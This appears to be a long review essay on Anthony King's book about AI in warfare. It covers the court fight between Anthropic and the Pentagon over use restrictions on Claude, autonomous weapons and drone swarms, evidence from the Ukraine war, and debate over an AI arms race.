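Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The Pentagon's objection has some force, because a commander can't sensibly plan around a phone call to a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves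 control over lawful uses of a critical system.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

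Anthropic gave the courts evidence that this last measure could cost it far more than the $200 million contract, with possible losses of hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

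Hegseth had used two statutes, so two courts heard the case. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Lin found it undisputed that the company could not do this. Once the military installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The limits on its use existed only in the contract. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

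The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The statute in the Washington case includes the words "otherwise manipulate", and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read them as requiring no bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this reading could treat an openly negotiated restriction as a security threat. Judge Karen Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion by deception. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20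 November that the court probably would.

Michael said on 10 September that the military had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and that Maven had switched months earlier, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing the models had passed on 1 September. Michael, who had reason to play down the difficulty of switching, said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. He also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake.

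The dispute complicates King's expectation that suppliers will gain influence because their products need constant revision. An installed Claude model doesn't change until the military accepts a new one. Anthropic could withhold future models or refuse to sign a contract, but it could do nothing to the copy already in use. SpaceX could restrict its service from one day to the next. A company's power over operations therefore depends heavily on who runs the system and how quickly the customer can replace it.

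The American state was clearly stronger than Anthropic, a single company with several competitors. It removed Anthropic from most of its classified systems in little more than six months and pressured the company's other customers. But the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April 2026, while the ban was in force, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

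The Pentagon had replaced one commercial supplier with others, so it still depended on the industry. At the meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and his threat to go elsewhere worked because this was true. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two restrictions, he would have had to accept them, compel a company to work for him or make do with a weaker model.

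## Autonomous weapons, arms-race fears and the book's reception

King expects people to go on commanding armed forces and doing most of the fighting, whichever company supplies the software. David Hume's warning about prediction can't establish this, but King also bases his doubts about automated war on what commanders do and what machine learning needs to work.

### Judgement, data and simulated battles

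King takes much of his account of command from Jon Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb. They distinguish prediction, which AI makes easier, from judgement, which commanders supply. A program might predict that an enemy convoy will reach a bridge at noon, but a commander still has to decide whether stopping it is worth cutting off the town across the river. King (2023) adds in *AI At War* that even Google and Amazon leave strategy to their managers.

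The distinction works better against AI generals than against autonomous weapons. A commander can judge in advance, for instance, that any enemy radar in a certain area is worth destroying, and leave a weapon to find them. Israel's Harpy has long worked this way, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). It flies around until someone switches on an air-defence radar, then crashes into it.

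King also argues that companies mostly work with clean data from fairly stable markets, whereas in war the data have gaps and the enemy jams sensors and plants false information. In 2023 he called machine learning so brittle that "even the tiniest change" in its surroundings or data made it useless.

Data can also be wrong without enemy interference. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, a system that estimated the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. KGB officers had an incentive to file reports, so they fed it bogus information. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described this case in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

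King thinks enthusiasts also trust simulations too much. In the AlphaDogfight trials of 2020, a program called Falco beat a human fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated combat. But the organisers gave Falco its opponent's exact position, and it favoured head-on gun attacks, which air forces ban in training because they are so dangerous. These objections are fair, but in 2023 AI programs flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, according to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and did not have to take over during the fights. A practice fight against a single known opponent is still much easier than combat, but the step from simulator to aircraft took only three years.

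### Drone swarms

King thinks drone swarms show the most potential of all the automated systems in development. In 2023, at the US Army's training centre at Fort Irwin in California, operators sent 97 drones against a designated target. They had programmed five groups to attack from different directions, which made the swarm harder to defend against. One person oversaw the attack remotely and could abort it.

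King calls this swarm essentially autonomous, but people had chosen the target and programmed the attack beforehand. The trial is therefore better evidence that drones can coordinate than that they can choose what to hit. The controller could call off the whole attack but could hardly have checked what each of the 97 drones was doing. If a swarm did choose its own targets, a person who could only abort the attack would have very little control over any one drone.

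In *Robot Wars*, King argues that forecasters overrate what swarms can do, neglect how much swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that swarms will favour the attacker.

King's main example of the limits of autonomous weapons is fighting in towns, where soldiers and civilians mix and the scene keeps changing. In 2023 he could see no obvious data for training a swarm to fight there. The war in Ukraine has weakened this objection. Reuters reported that by December 2024 a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video from the front. Developers can use such footage to train a program to recognize tanks, but it may be much less help in telling fighters from civilians on a crowded street.

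King cites the 2008 battle between American forces and a militia in Sadr City, a district of Baghdad, which shows how drones depend on other weapons. Drones helped to find the militia's rocket crews, but the Americans also used attack helicopters, and tanks and infantry protected the engineers who walled off part of the district. Drones can't search houses or hold a street after killing people in it.

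The attacker's advantage is limited because defenders also have drones and can stay hidden while the attacker has to move. King bases his forecast about the pace of war on this point.

### Faster strikes, slower campaigns

A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour would take 50 minutes to cross 25 kilometres of ground that enemy drones are watching. If the enemy needs an hour to spot a vehicle, identify it and fire, the truck may get through, but if it needs only five minutes, it has time for ten attempts. Speeding up this process, known as the kill chain, forces the other army to move at night, in small groups or not at all.

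King's example is Bakhmut, a town in eastern Ukraine that Russian forces fought for from July 2022 to May 2023. As the historian Kaushik Roy summarises the argument in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, even small formations could move only after their own side had destroyed the enemy's means of watching them, which took long exchanges of fire. Near the end of the book, King concludes from this that war at the speed of data may become "a long, slow struggle for small pieces of terrain".

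AI can't explain all of this. Roy compares Bakhmut to Verdun, but Verdun also lasted ten months, in 1916, without computers. At Bakhmut both armies relied heavily on artillery, and the Russian mercenary company Wagner sent convicts in repeated infantry attacks. In September 2022, during the battle for Bakhmut, Ukraine retook thousands of square kilometres near Kharkiv in about two weeks because Russia had left the area thinly defended. Surveillance slows an attack most when the defender also has enough troops and ammunition to act on what it sees.

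Later evidence is more favourable to King. Seely (2026) reports in *Ukraine is slowly winning and changing the rules of war* that by May 2026 the dangerous zone stretched about 25 kilometres on either side of the line of contact. Seely, a former British MP, counted 73 live video feeds in one Ukrainian operations room, compared with perhaps six in the British ones he had seen a decade or more earlier. Scharre also told Rodriguez that drones seemed to be making the front more static, because neither side could gather troops for an assault unseen. According to the University of Exeter, Rob Bassett Cross said at the book's launch that Henry V would recognise the muddy fighting on the ground in Ukraine, but that it took place under something more like Star Wars.

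*Obstructive Warfare*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, makes much the same forecast as King. It adds that armies will retreat into cities to escape sensors, which would make wars longer and kill more civilians. King extends his forecast to a possible war between the United States and China over Taiwan. This extension is more speculative because ships can't dig in as infantry can.

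### Autonomy in 2026

In June 2025 King wrote that true autonomy was "still rare in combat" and would remain so. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. Its makers had designed it to recognise propane tanks and crash into them, and its operators had launched it in the general direction of a petrol station.

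Sparrow wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but in the Jacobin interview he doubted that this drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the kind of target and the station. Yet once in the air it picked out a tank and attacked without further human action, which meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Sparrow thought the capability was old, but that the civilian deaths, Russia's use of such a weapon and its reliance on a widely available Nvidia chip were new.

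Jamming gives both armies a reason to use more of these drones, because they can finish an attack after losing the radio link that an ordinary drone depends on. Armies can instead connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, but the drone has to carry the cable. King was right that autonomy was rare, but his prediction that it would remain rare looks much weaker, because a simple program that recognises one kind of object can already be worth using.

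Britain's 2025 strategic defence review recommended massive investment in remotely controlled and autonomous systems. King objected that it greatly exaggerated what AI could do and neglected the need for soldiers. Ukraine had about 300,000 front-line troops, while the British army was to have only 73,000 troops and staff. Although a plan isn't evidence of practice, King used official plans to argue that governments mainly wanted AI for data and intelligence, and the review gives autonomous systems much more weight than those plans did.

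Scharre expects armed forces to adopt AI fastest in cyber operations, which already run at machine speed and don't have to wait for fuel or ammunition. Some malicious software already spreads and takes over computers by itself, but in October 2025 he told Rodriguez that people still wrote each new version. He thought language models were not yet good enough at software engineering to write new versions, and was sure they would improve but couldn't say how soon.

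As models get better at this, King's view that cyber operations need skilled people throughout becomes weaker, though somebody still has to judge whether an attack is worth making. King also holds that cyber attacks support conventional forces and can't replace them, and quotes a British general's remark that "You can't cyber your way across a river." Better malware alone would not refute that view.

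### Three fears about an arms race

Reviewers disagree about whether King believes in an AI arms race. Nimra Javed, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, credits him with dispelling the idea in her review for the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. She reasons that British and NATO strategies focus more on data than on autonomous killing. According to a review in India's World, however, King treats Chinese and American plans as signs of an emerging race.

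The second reading is closer to the text, though King attributes the phrase "AI arms race" to others. He calls AI "an existential security question which no serious military power can ignore any longer". In 2023 he found it plausible that better data, and the AI to process it, would give the United States or China a decisive military advantage over the other. If so, the two countries have a reason to compete even if neither builds autonomous weapons. Javed's inference holds only if an arms race has to be about such weapons.

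Scharre has a better reason to reject the term "arms race". He told Rodriguez that scholars usually define it as abnormally high military spending by competing countries, and Bloomberg had estimated that AI accounted for only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. "That's not even a priority," he said. He sees a competition to adopt AI instead. The leading American and Chinese laboratories may be only months apart, but he thinks the US military is at least five years behind what the laboratories can do, so the advantage goes to whichever armed forces learn to use AI well. This fits King's emphasis on organisation. Scharre's argument doesn't rule out a race in the looser sense of hurrying for fear of a rival, and he himself warned of a potential "arms race in speed".

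Most people worry about an arms race in the looser sense. The Irish Times' *Bytes and Bullets* (2026), a review of Steve Feldstein's book on military technology, calls its subject an AI arms race, and *AI: Seek and Destroy* (Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli, 2026) describes a "new global arms race". The phrase covers at least three separate fears, and King's evidence bears on them very differently.

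One fear is that cheap autonomous weapons will spread. King weakens the extreme version, in which a container of small drones becomes a weapon of mass destruction, by arguing that real swarms need operators, supplies and other weapons. He does much less to answer the fear of simpler weapons like the propane-seeking drone, which anyone with a common chip might copy. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026) finds that increasingly autonomous weapons are already proliferating. Scharre thinks the low price of these weapons helps smaller forces most, and notes that Ukraine neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with explosive boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars in all. Many of these weapons still have human pilots, so keeping people in control would not stop them spreading.

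Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014. Many want a binding treaty, but the talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block one. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

Another fear is that automated systems could escalate a conflict too quickly for people to stop it. Scharre compares this to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can intervene. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but no equivalent authority can pause a war between two countries. King's forecast of slow campaigns does little to address this fear, because a crisis between nuclear powers could get out of hand in an hour even if an army may need a year to take a town.

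Decision support may even make escalation more likely, though this is an inference from King's account, not his own conclusion. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty when a Soviet warning system signalled that five American missiles were on their way. He judged it a false alarm, because a real attack would have involved many more. This was decision support, since the system supplied a warning and a person decided how to respond, and it worked because Petrov doubted the warning. According to TechCentral, Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that AI tools used against Iran cut work that took hours or days to seconds. A commander could spend the time saved on checking, but if he thinks the enemy has similar tools, he has a strong reason to strike sooner instead.

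At the launch, Simona Soare objected that software may shape what a commander thinks by filtering what he sees. This objection matters most when time is short, because an officer with only five minutes has no time to ask for the raw intelligence and has to work from whatever the software shows him.

The remaining fear is that states will hurry AI into service before they have tested it properly. Some of King's evidence supports this fear, and none of it gives reason to dismiss it. He praises faster buying, such as Project Maven's 90-day trials, after which the Pentagon dropped any company that hadn't made progress. Short trials with real users can expose common faults quickly, but they are less likely to reveal rare, deadly ones. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, although the Patriot had been in service for almost two decades.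 The pressure to hurry applies to targeting software as much as to autonomous weapons.

### What reviewers made of the book

Javed praises King's combination of history, case studies and technical detail, and his attention to the legal position of civilian technicians. She finds some chapters too detailed about military systems, and says the first chapter relies on warnings from well-known experts without weighing them against practical limits. She also wants more comparison between countries. Her statement that the book "utterly disproves the notion of autonomous fighting" is a much stronger claim than King makes.

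Roy is more careful about time, saying that King deals with the present and the next five years and that the long-term future of military AI is unknown. But King looks up to ten years ahead, and even five years may be too far to predict for cyber operations, where Scharre expects the fastest change. Roy also says that King calls for "combined human-machine teams", an idea King spends a chapter rejecting.

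Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, places King "on the conservative end" of opinion about how far AI will transform war. This reservation is notable because it appears in an endorsement on the publisher's page, where readers expect praise. Watling calls King's points about the limits of AI "important caveats", but he thinks the book's true value is its account of how the technology industry is changing relations between soldiers and civilians.
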